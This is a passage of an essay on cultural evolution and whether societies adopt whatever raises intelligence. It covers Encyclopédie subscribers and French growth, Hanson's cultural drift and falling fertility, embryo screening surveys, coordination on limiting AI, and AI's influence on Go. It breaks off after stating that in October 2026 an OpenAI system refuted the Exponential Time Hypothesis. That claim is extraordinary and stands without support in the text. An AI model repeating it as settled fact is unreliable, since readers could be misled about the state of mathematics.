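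Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2014), in *Human Capital and Industrialization*, tested this idea in France. They used a publisher's list of subscribers to the *Encyclopédie* to find out where the minority lived. The *Encyclopédie* was the most important collection of scientific and technical knowledge of its time. The list covers an edition printed in 1777–79 and includes 7,081 subscriptions in France. Of the 193 cities in the study, 85 had at least one subscriber.

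Between 1750 and 1850, cities with subscribers typically grew by about two-thirds, and cities without them by about 30 per cent. Bigger cities were more likely to have a subscriber, but the gap was nearly as large between cities of similar size. Cities with more subscribers per inhabitant also grew faster. Between 1700 and 1750, before French industry took off, the researchers found no clear link between subscribers and growth.

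Literacy, measured by the share of men who could sign their wedding certificates, gave a different result. More literate regions had taller soldiers, a sign of better living standards, both before 1750 and in the 1820s, but literacy did not predict which cities would grow. Neither did total book sales by one of the *Encyclopédie*'s publishers, so the subscriptions were not just a sign that people in prosperous places bought more books.

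Subscribers tended to be rich, but wealth alone does not seem to explain the growth. Places with many noble families, a sign of local wealth, tended to grow faster only if they also had many subscribers. Knowledge may have helped mainly in industries where inventors were active. In a survey of more than 14,000 firms from 1839–47, firms in those industries were more productive in regions with many subscribers, but firms in older industries were not. The result also holds for cities that had scientific societies before 1750, so early industrial growth cannot simply have created the demand for the *Encyclopédie*.

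Squicciarini and Voigtländer do not claim that the *Encyclopédie* created this knowledge, or that knowledge was the deepest cause of growth. Educated minorities had lived in much the same cities for a long time, partly because many Huguenots, France's Protestants, had settled there. Employment restrictions had pushed them towards trade, industry and finance. For at least half a century these minorities had no clear effect on how fast their cities grew. Their knowledge became valuable when technology began to advance quickly, which fits Mokyr's account better than the idea that knowledge drives change wherever people pursue it.

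### Schools on the eve of a revolution

Educated people also tried to change institutions. Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2016), in *Knowledge Elites and Modernization*, examined the lists of complaints and suggestions that Louis XVI requested from his subjects shortly before the French Revolution. Only 24 per cent of the lists from commoners mentioned a national system of education, and 29 per cent were clearly democratic. Demands for mass education and democracy were more common in districts with many *Encyclopédie* subscribers. Literacy predicted demands for democracy but not for mass education.

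Revolutionary governments planned free schools for all but lacked the money and stability to build them. A law of 1833 succeeded, relying heavily on local committees. Within four years the number of schools had risen by half. By mid-century, places with more subscribers in the 1770s had a larger share of their children in school. Employers' demand for skilled workers probably doesn't explain this, because the wage gap between skilled and unskilled workers was smaller in those places than elsewhere. Educated people apparently wanted schools for their own reasons, and acted when the government gave them the chance.

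More pupils in these places also spoke French, which Squicciarini and Voigtländer count as a sign of modernization. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes a professor of Catalan philology who sees the spread of French very differently. He describes a country where grandparents and grandchildren often have different languages, and the young are ashamed of their elders' language. We can judge from school enrolment whether a reform achieved its aim, but not whether the aim was worth the loss of a language.

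### Reasoning about right and wrong

Pinker argues that reasoning improves people's aims as well as their methods. According to Big Think's summary, he holds that people who reason abstractly can step back from their own experience and state their views in universal terms. For example, a man who objects to being enslaved will find that most of his reasons apply equally to anyone he might enslave. Quillette, in an interview with Pinker, credits the philosopher Peter Singer with the image of an "escalator of reason", meaning that reasoning keeps leading people to take more people's interests into account.

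Pinker thinks this escalator sped up in the twentieth century. He suggests that better abstract reasoning, which shows in rising IQ scores, brought a "moral Flynn effect" that turned people away from violence. Big Think notes that in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* he attributes "moral stupidity" to people of past eras who regarded other groups as subhuman. Muthukrishna and Henrich have doubts about what IQ tests measure, but these barely weaken Pinker's argument, because they think abstract classification is one of the skills that improved.

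The timing is a bigger problem. Pinker, in *Enlightenment Wars*, says that slavery, imperialism and genocide are as old as civilization and that people first singled them out as evils to eliminate during the Enlightenment. That was more than a century before psychologists had IQ tests, so rising scores cannot be evidence for what caused that change. Scores were also rising in the decades of the two world wars. In Pinker and Goldstein's dialogue *The long reach of reason* (2012), the philosopher Rebecca Goldstein persuades Pinker that reason drives moral progress, and they allow that its effects can take generations. They may be right, but such a long delay makes it hard to separate the effects of reasoning from those of everything else that changed.

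The New Atlantis' *Swords into Syllogisms* lists the other causes Pinker himself names: commerce, the power of the state, cosmopolitanism and what he calls feminization. A state that punishes murderers can reduce violence even if nobody reasons better. Law & Liberty's *The Promise and Limits of Rationality* observes that researchers cannot rerun history with one cause removed. It adds that individual voters have little reason to study policy, because a single vote almost never decides an election. Its reviewer therefore puts more hope in institutions that reward people for being right, such as prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, quoted in IdeaFestival's *Our broad, sober, rational, far-reaching sympathies*, is uneasy that Pinker's story is flattering to educated Western liberals. That is a reason to check the evidence carefully, but it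 doesn't show that the story is false.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch offers an explanation of why reason changes some societies much more than others. He divides memes, the biologist Richard Dawkins's word for ideas that people copy, by how they spread. According to the notes *Memes (Deutsch)*, rational memes spread because people examine them and find them good explanations, so criticism can improve them. Anti-rational memes spread by disabling criticism, for example through taboos or fear. Most of the important ideas in dynamic societies are rational memes, while static societies depend on anti-rational ones.

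In *The evolution of culture*, Deutsch recalls a former pupil of an English public school (an exclusive private school) saying that such schools exist to cause "distinctive scars" by which others can recognise their pupils for life. Such a school could last for centuries if its scarred pupils grew up believing that scars were a proper part of education. On Deutsch's view, then, the Intelligence Principle describes only societies that tolerate criticism.

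But his distinction concerns how an idea survives, not whether it is useful. The food taboos that protect pregnant women in Fiji would look anti-rational to a visitor who heard the women's conflicting explanations. *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019), an essay prompted by Henrich's book about such customs, *The Secret of Our Success*, calls reason an "asymmetric weapon" because people who are right can use it better than people who are wrong. Violence serves both equally well. The essay then raises the possibility that reason sometimes favours the wrong side. For example, a cook might win the argument for dropping every step of manioc preparation that nobody could justify, and poison her family as a result.

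### Hanson's case against reason

The economist Robin Hanson extends this worry from recipes to the norms of whole societies. In *Reason's Overreach*, he starts from the premise that reason needs data. People have plenty of data about decisions that many of them make often and whose results they soon see, such as how to run a shop. They have much less about decisions that few people make or that people make rarely.

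Norms about marriage, work or religion are especially hard to learn about. One person can seldom change them, either because others punish those who deviate or because a norm works only when most people follow it, like driving on the left. To find out how such a norm affects a society's survival, we would have to know how changing it would alter everyone's behaviour and how that behaviour would affect the society over generations. These effects take longer to appear in larger societies, and there are fewer large societies to compare. For example, we have at most one case, still unfinished, of what happens over two centuries when an industrial civilization stops expecting people to marry.

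Hanson adds that most reformers don't try to answer this question. They ask whether a change would make people happier or reduce suffering, and either assume that it would also help their society survive or don't much care. His argument is therefore compatible with much of Pinker's. People don't have to wait two centuries to see that slaves suffer, so they might be good at using reason to recognize cruelty and still be bad at predicting which societies will last.

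Hanson thinks natural selection used to weed out harmful norms, which reason cannot do. In *Our Big Oops*, he describes the world of 300 years ago as hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures, which were reluctant to change and often faced war, famine and disease. Neighbours soon replaced any culture that adopted a harmful norm. States have since merged these cultures into a few hundred nations, whose elites now share much of a single world culture, and cultures now rarely die. The world economy doubles in less than 20 years, so norms go out of date faster than they did when the population took about a thousand years to double. People also admire activists who change norms for reasons that have little to do with survival. Hanson compares these changes to driving faster on a winding road with poor visibility and loose steering.

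Hanson calls the result cultural drift, a change in shared values that selection no longer corrects. The change need not be random, because once selection relaxes, people may return to habits that farming societies had suppressed, with more leisure and travel and less religion and self-control. Hanson exempts technology and business practices because one firm can try something new and others can copy it if it works. He thinks these are improving at record rates, so he and Mokyr agree about much of the past two centuries.

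The argument also requires selection between cultures to matter more than improvement within them. Hanson offers two comparisons as evidence for this in *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*. More of today's life descends from species in small, fragmented habitats, such as coral reefs and rivers, than from species in large ones. Industries with many small firms also innovate more than those with a few big ones. These comparisons are suggestive, but small firms may innovate more for other reasons, such as having less to lose from a new product.

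### Falling birth rates

Hanson's main example of drift is the worldwide fall in fertility. He writes in *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?* that a healthy species doesn't decline in times of plenty, peace and health. He lists nine suggested causes. For example, contraception lets people have sex without having children, pensions replace children as security in old age, and the pursuit of status leads people to cities and through long years of education. In each case, circumstances have changed so that an old habit no longer has the result it used to have. Hanson accepts that these explanations may be right, but thinks a healthy process of cultural evolution would correct the mismatch much sooner.

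To estimate how much sooner, he asked five large language models, and their median answer was a factor of about 5.5. By that estimate, a mistake that once took 50 years to correct would now take about 275. This is very weak evidence, because the question assumed the disputed claim that cultural evolution used to be healthier.

If the trend continues, Hanson expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, and innovation to slow to a stop. Insular religious groups with many children, such as the Amish and the strictly Orthodox Jewish Haredim, have been doubling about every 20 years. A group of 300,000 that kept doubling at that rate would number almost 10 billion after three centuries. But it would have to maintain its birth rate and its children's loyalty for 15 doublings, while growing much too large to live on the margins of another society.

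The prediction about innovation is also uncertain. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* notes that Charles Jones, the economist whose model Hanson cites, said his results were "not a forecast". Boyd, whose work links toolkits to population size, doubts that the link is as strong now that universities and other institutions organize research. Hanson thinks Boyd has overlooked the relevant economics, though he grants that cheap human-level AI could replace the missing innovators.

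### Correction without extinction

Societies can also correct mistakes without selection. Agronomists can warn a government that a crop is failing before anyone starves, and a government can copy a neighbour's law without being conquered. The French school law of 1833 deliberately changed the habits of millions of people, and its supporters could count the new schools. The number of schools doesn't show what schooling does to a society over two centuries, as Hanson could object, but the effects of keeping old norms are also unknown, because those norms evolved in conditions that no longer exist.

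Falling fertility is an odd example of a problem that people cannot detect by reasoning, since statisticians count births every year and Hanson can list nine plausible reasons for the decline. If societies fail to respond, it may be because people disagree about what they would give up to have more children. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* reviews possible remedies, from subsidies for unusual communities to a larger role for markets in family life, and finds that each conflicts with modern values or laws. It also notes that most attempts by states to engineer culture have failed, often with terrible results. That record supports Hanson's doubts about planners, but the conflict with values and laws means that the obstacle is partly a lack of will.

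Another difficulty is that a culture can be adaptive without being good. The essay *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view drift is a problem. If the Amish replace secular liberals, selection has worked as Hanson says it should. The losses he fears, such as less innovation and a less liberal world, are losses by the values of the culture that is dying out. Hanson replies that lineages that die out cannot achieve anything else, so people who want lasting influence have to care about survival. This gives them a reason to value survival, but not to value it above everything else.

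Values that lead to small families, like admiration for celibacy, have spread around the world even though the people who hold them pass on fewer genes. Hanson acknowledges that people still copy high-status elites, but says that ideas of what deserves status have drifted too. So selection among ideas still operates, but it no longer favours the outcomes he wants.

Deutsch calls biological evolution a "grim process" of war, plunder and deceit, and warns that people who think cultural evolution works the same way usually end up opposing change or condoning immoral behaviour. Hanson mentions that reviving poverty, war and disease might restore selection, but he recognizes that this would do severe harm.

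Selection on whole cultures may also never have been as strong as he assumes. Suppose that half of all villages have a harmful norm, that 10 per cent of these die out each generation, compared with 5 per cent of the others, and that the survivors fill the empty places in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of villages with the norm to villages without it is then multiplied by 0.90/0.95 each generation. At that rate, the norm's share takes about 41 generations, or roughly 1,000 years, to fall from 50 to 10 per cent. For it to fall that far in 50 years, villages with the norm would have to survive each generation at only a third of the rate of the others, and selection that strong must have been rare outside disasters.

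If peasants did correct their norms within a lifetime or two, they probably did so mostly by copying neighbours who were doing better. Ivan raises a related objection to Hanson, that cultures, unlike species, have no clear boundaries. He suggests that the finance departments of two companies may have more in common with each other than with their own companies' engineers. Reading, travel and statistics have made it easier to see who is doing better. But people can only learn from a neighbour who does something different, so Hanson's worry about shrinking variety remains even if he is wrong about how often cultures died.

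### Where the Intelligence Principle fits

The principle fits industrial technology well from about 1750 on, as long as "intelligence" mainly means knowledge. Engineers could try a new design, see the result and explain it to others, and firms that ignored better methods lost business to firms that used them. The principle fits institutions less well. Knowledge helped reformers design and demand schools, but whether reformers got those schools depended on who held power and what the government would pay for.

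It describes values worst. Reasoning has probably helped to widen moral concern, although nobody has separated its effect from those of trade and stronger states. But people who use engines already agree that burning less coal is better, whereas people who change their values may also change the standard by which they judge the result. Even the pursuit of knowledge can harm a society in ways it notices late, or notices and accepts. If long education is one reason people have fewer children, as Hanson suggests, the most educated populations could shrink while less educated ones grow. Dick expected societies that neglected intelligence to lose out to those that pursued it, but birth rates could produce the opposite result.

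## Whether societies adopt whatever raises intelligence

Dick's forecast depends on societies improving intelligence wherever they can, whatever motivated them in the past. But "it will be improved" can mean three things. It can mean that people want more intelligence and will accept it when it is offered, that they will have to accept it even if they dislike it because their rivals do, or that somebody will develop it eventually unless science and technology stop altogether. Each claim needs different evidence. A poll can measure whether people want more intelligence, but it can't show whether they would adopt something they dislike once their competitors had. The third claim sets no deadline, so even a long period of refusal can't refute it.

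### Demand, rivalry and time

Governments already do a lot to protect people's minds. *Smart Policy* (Bostrom and Roache, 2009) lists limits on lead in paint and tap water, compulsory helmets, folic acid in cereals and compulsory schooling. Some of these measures also protect health in general, but Bostrom and Roache think that governments try harder when cognition is at risk. They know of no public policy intended to reduce cognition. Individuals also have reasons to want better cognition. People with higher IQ scores tend to be healthier, have fewer accidents and do better at school, although these correlations don't show that raising someone's score would bring all these benefits.

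Policies of the kind they could not find have existed, at least if schooling counts as improving cognition, as Bostrom and Roache think it does. Before the American Civil War, several Southern states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read. The slaveholders who supported these laws sent their own children to school. People may want intelligence for themselves and still want to keep it from others, so demand doesn't guarantee that a whole society will become more intelligent.

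Competition can push societies to adopt a technology even if nobody wants the result. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, of the AI company Google DeepMind, explained how in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Critics of the idea that technology controls history often say that a new technology only gives societies an option. Dafoe answers that military and economic competition then forces them to take it. Groups are free to ignore the technology at first, but if one group uses it to become richer or stronger, the others eventually have to adopt it or lose resources to that group. This can happen without a war because people can foresee the danger and adapt early, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of building planes and watching them crash.

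Competition of this kind can lead everyone to adopt something that leaves them all worse off. Suppose adopting a technology uses up 1 unit of a state's resources, and a state that adopts it alone takes 3 units from its rival. The lone adopter gains 2 and the rival loses 3. If both adopt, neither takes anything from the other and each loses 1. Each state does better by adopting, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither had. Both could gain from an agreement not to adopt the technology, provided each could check whether the other was complying.

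Rivals force each other to adopt only what helps them compete, which may be intelligence but may also be cheaper steel or more obedient soldiers. Dafoe acknowledges that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era and that the world shares much more of its culture than it did a century ago, which can weaken this selection pressure.

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) states the long-run claim as the technological completion conjecture: if scientific and technological development doesn't effectively stop, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture doesn't require societies to be enthusiastic about a technology or to have enemies. A society may neglect one line of research for a long time, but other research may open an indirect route to the same capability, or better instruments and theories may make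 the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. The conjecture would be false if some possible technology were so difficult that no amount of effort could produce it, or if people could develop a technology but never did. Development could also stop before it was complete, for example because of a catastrophe.

Even if the conjecture is true, it sets no date, so it doesn't support Dick's thousand-year boundary. Bostrom also points out that people may obtain a capability and not use it. A society might know how to raise children's intelligence and not do it. With AI, the gap between knowing how and doing it is narrower, because engineers can't be sure that a design is more intelligent than earlier ones until they have built it. Anyone who has the finished system can then copy it cheaply.

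### What counts as raising intelligence

The claim that societies adopt whatever raises intelligence is easier to defend the more things count as raising it. Bostrom and Sandberg (2009), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, count anything that strengthens core mental capacities, such as attention, understanding, memory and reasoning, by improving how information is processed inside or outside the head. Schooling, coffee and meditation can qualify, and writing and software count as much as drugs or brain implants. Bostrom and Roache add the World Wide Web, scientific journals and the convention against attacking an opponent's character in an argument.

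Every society teaches its children, so under a definition this broad, saying that societies adopt cognitive enhancement means little more than that they have culture. Bostrom and Sandberg have a good reason to define it broadly, because they want to show that regulators treat some ways of improving the mind differently from others without much justification. But the popularity of coffee and primary schools is poor evidence that people will accept brain implants, let alone machines more intelligent than themselves.

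Bostrom and Sandberg count something as an enhancement only if it improves core capacities, not just a narrow skill or knowledge of one subject. Learning to concentrate counts, but learning to build a kayak doesn't. They also distinguish crystallized intelligence, which includes learned methods such as the rules of multiplication, from fluid intelligence, the general ability to solve problems. Crystallized intelligence is easier to raise. Like Muthukrishna and Henrich, they attribute the long rise in IQ scores mostly to particular skills. If so, societies have had many chances to spread useful mental methods but few to raise the general ability that Dick's forecast is about.

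The available methods also differ in how widely their benefits apply. Bostrom and Roache report that memory tricks can improve performance by 1,000 per cent or more, but only on specific tasks such as memorizing digits. Drugs typically improved scores on a laboratory test by 10 to 20 per cent, possibly across a wider range of tasks, but nobody knew how well these gains carried over into ordinary life. Licensing rules have also unintentionally held such drugs back. Regulators approve medicines for diseases, so a company had no obvious way to get approval for a pill that would help healthy people think better.

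To test the claim that societies adopt whatever raises intelligence, we have to name a method, say whose intelligence it raises and give a date by which societies should have adopted it.

### Schools, salt and leaded petrol

Mass schooling passes this test. Nearly every government now requires children to attend school, and the Norwegian reform suggests that extra years of it raise IQ scores. Both demand and rivalry helped it spread. Educated people in eighteenth-century France asked for schools before local employers had much use for schooling. Japan's leaders announced a plan for universal elementary schooling in 1872, soon after they saw from Western warships how far behind the country was. Governments also wanted schools to produce loyal citizens who spoke the national language, so the spread of schooling doesn't show that they mainly aimed to raise intelligence.

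Iodized salt raised intelligence almost by accident. Swiss and American producers began adding iodine to table salt in the 1920s to prevent goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland in the neck, but a shortage of iodine in pregnancy or early childhood can also impair brain development. Most of the world's households now use iodized salt. It was easy to adopt because it costs very little and requires no effort from the people who eat it. Its spread therefore does not show that societies would accept an improvement that was expensive, risky or morally disputed.

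In the 1920s, American companies began to sell petrol containing lead, which made engines run better and harmed children's brains. Some doctors warned of the danger at the start, but governments took about half a century to begin removing the lead, and the last country stopped selling leaded petrol for cars only in 2021. For much of that time, few people knew how little lead it took to do harm. The eventual removal of lead supports the view that governments value cognition, but the delay shows that they also value other things, such as cheap and powerful engines.

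### Guns and printed books

Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns held back firearms for more than two centuries. Japanese weapons fell far behind European ones, although some lords kept arsenals and farmers used matchlock guns against wild animals. Dafoe overstated the case when he told 80,000 Hours that the government brought the gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns, and that the country eventually lost the technology. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. He gave the Japanese white flags to signal when they wanted a bombardment to stop, and said he would return with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government sent people abroad to learn everything they could about Western industry.

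Dafoe's mechanism explains this ending well. It also helps explain why Japan could wait so long, because the sea made invasion difficult and a single government controlled the country. Economic pressure can also end a refusal, though less dramatically. In another of Dafoe's examples, from the historian Thomas Hughes, Britain kept small local power systems that suited its preference for local democracy until they became too expensive, and then built a national grid.

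Printed books help knowledge grow, but the Ottoman Empire made little use of them for more than 250 years after Gutenberg. Although Jews, Armenians and Greeks in the empire printed in their own scripts, the first Ottoman press for Turkish books in Arabic script published nothing until 1729. Historians disagree about whether the sultans had forbidden such printing or readers and scribes simply preferred manuscripts. Either way, a powerful state with European rivals went so long without a valuable aid to knowledge that it is hard to reconcile with the claim that any society takes such opportunities.

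*No True Scotland* collects other surprising cases of technological divergence among premodern societies. It argues that these cases suggest technology has more viable paths than we would naively assume, but it also raises the question of how far they apply to the modern era. They probably apply less, since a modern state learns about a rival's invention within days and oceans don't stop software from spreading.

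### Choosing embryos for intelligence

Embryo screening is a better test of demand than salt or schooling because it can target intelligence openly. In vitro fertilization (IVF) often produces several embryos. A company can add up the small effects of many genetic variants in each embryo to predict traits such as height or how far the child will go in education. The parents then choose which embryo to implant.

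For *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos* (2023), Meyer, Tan and colleagues surveyed 6,823 Americans in January 2022. They randomly assigned each person to answer questions about embryo screening, gene editing of embryos or a preparation course for the SAT, a college admissions test. They asked participants to imagine that the service was free and safe, and would raise their child's chance of attending one of the top 100 colleges from 3 to 5 per cent. They also asked those in the two genetic groups to imagine that they were already using IVF.

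| Answer | Gene editing | Embryo screening | SAT course |
|---|---|---|---|
| No moral objection | 41% | 58% | 76% |
| Average stated likelihood of using it | 34% | 43% | 69% |
| More than 50% likely to use it | 28% | 38% | 68% |

Demand for embryo screening is therefore substantial even when the benefit is only two percentage points. But the SAT course was far more popular, although it was said to bring the same benefit, so people care about the method as well as the result. The survey's assumptions also removed the main obstacles, since IVF is expensive and unpleasant, and only a few percent of births in the United States result from it. A larger benefit might attract more people, but real prices would put many off.

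Meyer and colleagues also told some participants that nine in ten people in their position used the service, and others that one in ten did. Those who heard the higher figure were on average 5 percentage points more willing to use embryo screening. This is a mild form of the pressure Dafoe describes, although some participants may just have taken wide use as a sign that the service was good. People under 35, who are more likely to face the choice, put their likelihood of using it at 48 per cent on average.

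Approval doesn't always extend from health to intelligence. In a second American survey of more than 1,400 people, 72 per cent approved of embryo screening in general and 77 per cent approved of choosing embryos by their risk of some physical health conditions (Medical Xpress, 2024). However, a company can use screening for health to develop screening for intelligence, which is the indirect route that Bostrom's conjecture relies on. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that the American firms Genomic Prediction and Orchid screened embryos for disease but refused to offer selection for traits such as height and IQ, even though this was a trivial extension of their technology. In 2025 the startup Nucleus announced that it would offer such selection in partnership with Genomic Prediction.

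By May 2026 Americans could also go to Herasight, which screens embryos for height, longevity and IQ (NPR, *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*, 2026). There is still no agreed standard for how accurate such predictions should be before anyone uses them (Live Science, 2026). The United States has treated these choices as private. Some 70 countries do not permit gene editing of embryos, which could in principle change intelligence much more than screening could.

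Opposition may fade, as it did with IVF. Meyer and colleagues note that most Americans objected to IVF in 1969, but more than 60 per cent supported it in 1978, a month after the first IVF baby was born. In their own survey, only 6 per cent called IVF morally wrong. But IVF gave people children they could not otherwise have had, which is a much stronger reason to change one's mind than a slightly better chance of getting into a good college.

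Even parents who would use the technology might have good reason to vote against it. In *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, Sparrow (2015) imagines that enhancements improve as quickly as phones do. A child enhanced as an embryo can't get the newer version later, so she might be ahead of others for two or three years in her early twenties and then spend decades losing jobs to people born slightly later. Sparrow concludes that people could rationally prefer a ban, even if the enhancements brought some absolute benefits. His argument fails if the technology improves slowly, and so far embryo screening promises only small gains. But it shows why we can't infer that parents who buy an enhancement are glad it exists.

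### AI as the largest test

More than a billion people now use AI, and most can stop whenever they like, so their continued use is strong evidence of demand. Use at work is harder to interpret because some employees choose it, while others are following instructions or keeping up with colleagues.

Firms can have mixed motives too. A firm that spends on AI without a visible return may fear falling behind, as Dafoe would expect, or may be waiting for the investment to pay off. Competition forces firms to adopt AI only where those without it lose business to those that use it.

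The history of AI gives the long-run claim some support. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that researchers had important ideas about training neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, well before computing was cheap enough for them to have much effect. He thinks that if those researchers had missed the ideas, somebody else would probably have found them once any PhD student could afford to experiment. In Bostrom's conjecture, a neglected route becomes easy in the same way. The example also suggests that a ban on AI research would become harder to enforce as computing got cheaper, although the largest models still need huge data centres, which are difficult to hide.

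Wide use of AI doesn't show that people welcome the pace of its development. A person may like today's chatbots but fear their successors, or may use AI because everybody else does, like the states in the earlier example that would both have preferred to refrain. To find out how much restraint people want, we would have to ask them directly, and ask what they would give up to get it.

Restraint also depends on people believing that it is possible. Dafoe describes critics who object that human-level AI is not inevitable, and that talking as if it were discourages citizens from imagining alternatives. He replies that people who want to shape history need a realistic idea of what they can change, so they don't waste effort where competition will cancel it out.

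On that view, a limit that all AI companies share is more likely to hold than one company's promise to show restraint, because keeping it puts nobody at a disadvantage. But the companies would need a measure that rivals can check. One possibility is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means, roughly, that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower number means better predictions. Companies could get around a perplexity limit with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. This can make a model better at solving problems without making it much better at predicting text.

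Governments could supply the enforcement that companies lack, but one country's law would generally not bind companies developing AI elsewhere.

### Whether one failure is enough

Dick's defenders can reply that people who want to hold back AI have to succeed everywhere, while a single developer can undo their work. The number of possible developers therefore matters as much as time. Suppose that ten countries could each build a forbidden AI, and that each has an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so in any year. The chance that none has built it after 30 years is 0.99 to the power 300, or about 5 per cent. Now suppose that they join an inspection agreement that nobody can evade while it lasts, and that has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year. The chance that it survives for 30 years is 0.99 to the power 30, or about 74 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real inspectors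 miss things, but the example shows how much coordination could change the odds. A single world authority, which Bostrom calls a singleton, might refuse for even longer.

A single breach also doesn't always lead to general adoption. A scientist in China illicitly edited the genes of embryos that became three children, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Meyer and colleagues' survey article reported that nobody else had since produced children from gene-edited embryos, and that experts had called for a global moratorium. Trait selection by embryo-screening companies did spread, and parents soon had several firms to choose from. This may be because Nucleus had a product that customers wanted and competitors could easily match, whereas the scientist in China had shown other scientists no advantage worth the risk to a child. AI resembles trait selection in this respect, because a company with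 a more capable model can win its rivals' customers, and a stolen copy works as well as the original.

Refusing a technology can change what happens next even if the refusal eventually fails. Bostrom says that the results of completing all possible technologies may depend on the order in which they arrive. Dafoe's example is the seatbelt, which drivers waited decades for but engineers could have invented before the car. Researchers can also develop a vaccine before a disease spreads, or make a safer substitute cheap enough to compete with a dangerous technology. Dafoe sees the whole field of AI safety as an attempt of this kind, because it puts more work into safety than the market would.

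He also doubts that such efforts will often succeed. A planner has to see two viable technological paths, predict where each leads, and move resources to the better one. Businesses are already looking hard for the next viable step, so a planner will seldom see it before they do, and nobody is good at predicting a technology's indirect effects. His doubts apply most to choosing between whole paths of development. People who delay a technology they can already foresee have an easier task, because they only need to use the extra time to prepare for it.

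Dafoe adds that large investments are hard to reverse once people have built the infrastructure and learned the skills they require. Limits on AI are therefore likely to be easier to impose before companies and governments depend on systems more capable than people. If a 30-year delay gave researchers time to work out how to control such systems, the ones eventually built might be just as intelligent, but people would have more control over them.

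## How AI enters the making, passing on and choosing of culture

People can use a machine without being displaced by it. A novelist whose software checks her spelling still writes her own novels. Dick's forecast is about machines that make culture themselves, and most of what AI does today falls between these two cases.

We can distinguish four degrees to which AI displaces people in cultural evolution. The first three depend on what would happen if AI disappeared. AI is a tool if people would still produce the same cultural variants, only more slowly. It is a contributor if some variants would be missing, and the main source if most would be. In the fourth degree, culture no longer depends on people, because it would go on developing if they disappeared. People can still lead cultural evolution when AI is a tool or a contributor, but not once it is the main source.

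AI can reach different degrees in different parts of the process. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, in *Machine culture* (2023), use that term for culture that machines generate or mediate, and they examine variation, transmission and selection separately. A music service's recommendation software, for example, adds no new songs but affects which ones people hear. Combining their framework with the four degrees gives this scheme:

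| Degree | Variation | Transmission | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | AI carries out a person's idea | AI delivers what one person teaches another | AI sorts variants by a rule that a person gives it |
| Contributor | AI produces some new variants | People learn some things from AI | AI settles some of what spreads |
| Main source | AI produces most new variants | People learn most things from AI | AI settles most of what spreads |
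| No longer needs people | AI systems build on one another's variants | AI systems learn from one another | AI systems keep or drop variants without human judgement |

We can't tell which degree AI has reached from the volume of its output alone. A program can write a million poems in a day, but they don't affect culture if nobody reads them.

### Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. AlphaGo had first learned from human games and then improved by playing against itself. Its 37th move in the second game broke with a long tradition of securing the edges first. The program estimated that a human would play that move one time in 10,000.

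*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. It measured the quality of each move by using a strong Go program to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's preferred move. The quality of human play hardly improved in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory, then rose suddenly. Players also made more previously unrecorded moves, and these new moves became associated with better play. Some of them differed from both AlphaGo's innovations and earlier human play, so the players were doing more than memorising AlphaGo's moves.

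*Computers and chess masters* reviews related work that measured the gain in Go. The quality of players' moves was stable until a free program similar to AlphaGo came out in early 2017. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and levelled off two points higher in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the program, did not improve significantly, while comparable players outside the army did. Soldiers may also have had less time to practise, but the comparison is good evidence that AI caused much of the improvement.

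The style of play changed less than one might expect. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analysed the first two moves of 118,348 games played between humans from 1600 to 2024. The mix of openings changed unusually fast around 2018, but within a few years the rate of change returned to its pre-AlphaGo level. No new families of openings appeared, whereas young professionals in the early 1930s had introduced many. But two moves are a small part of a game, and players may have learned more from AI about the middle of the game than the start.

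Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured "tension" in whole games from 1980 to 2026. Tension is roughly how much the fate of each part of the board depends on the others. Random play produces more of it than expert play does for most of the game, so it isn't in itself a sign of skill. Tension has risen among professionals, which suggests that they now leave more conflicts unresolved at once, as strong programs do. The rise began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo's victory, though AlphaGo probably accelerated it. Cerioli and colleagues connect the start of the rise with older Go programs, which were still much weaker than professionals. Online play, which had been spreading since the 1990s, is another possible cause.

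AI contributes to variation in Go. Professionals would lack some of their best ideas without AI, but they have combined those ideas with their own and with openings that are mostly older than the programs.

### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has *n* yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions, each of which holds if at least one of three particular choices comes out the required way. The task is to find choices that satisfy every condition, or to show that none exist. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, or about a million trillion trillion for 100 choices. Cleverer methods need fewer steps, but the hypothesis was that the time for any method must still grow exponentially, at least as fast as *c*ⁿ for some fixed number *c* above 1. The new algorithm's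 time grows more slowly than *c*ⁿ for every *c* above 1.

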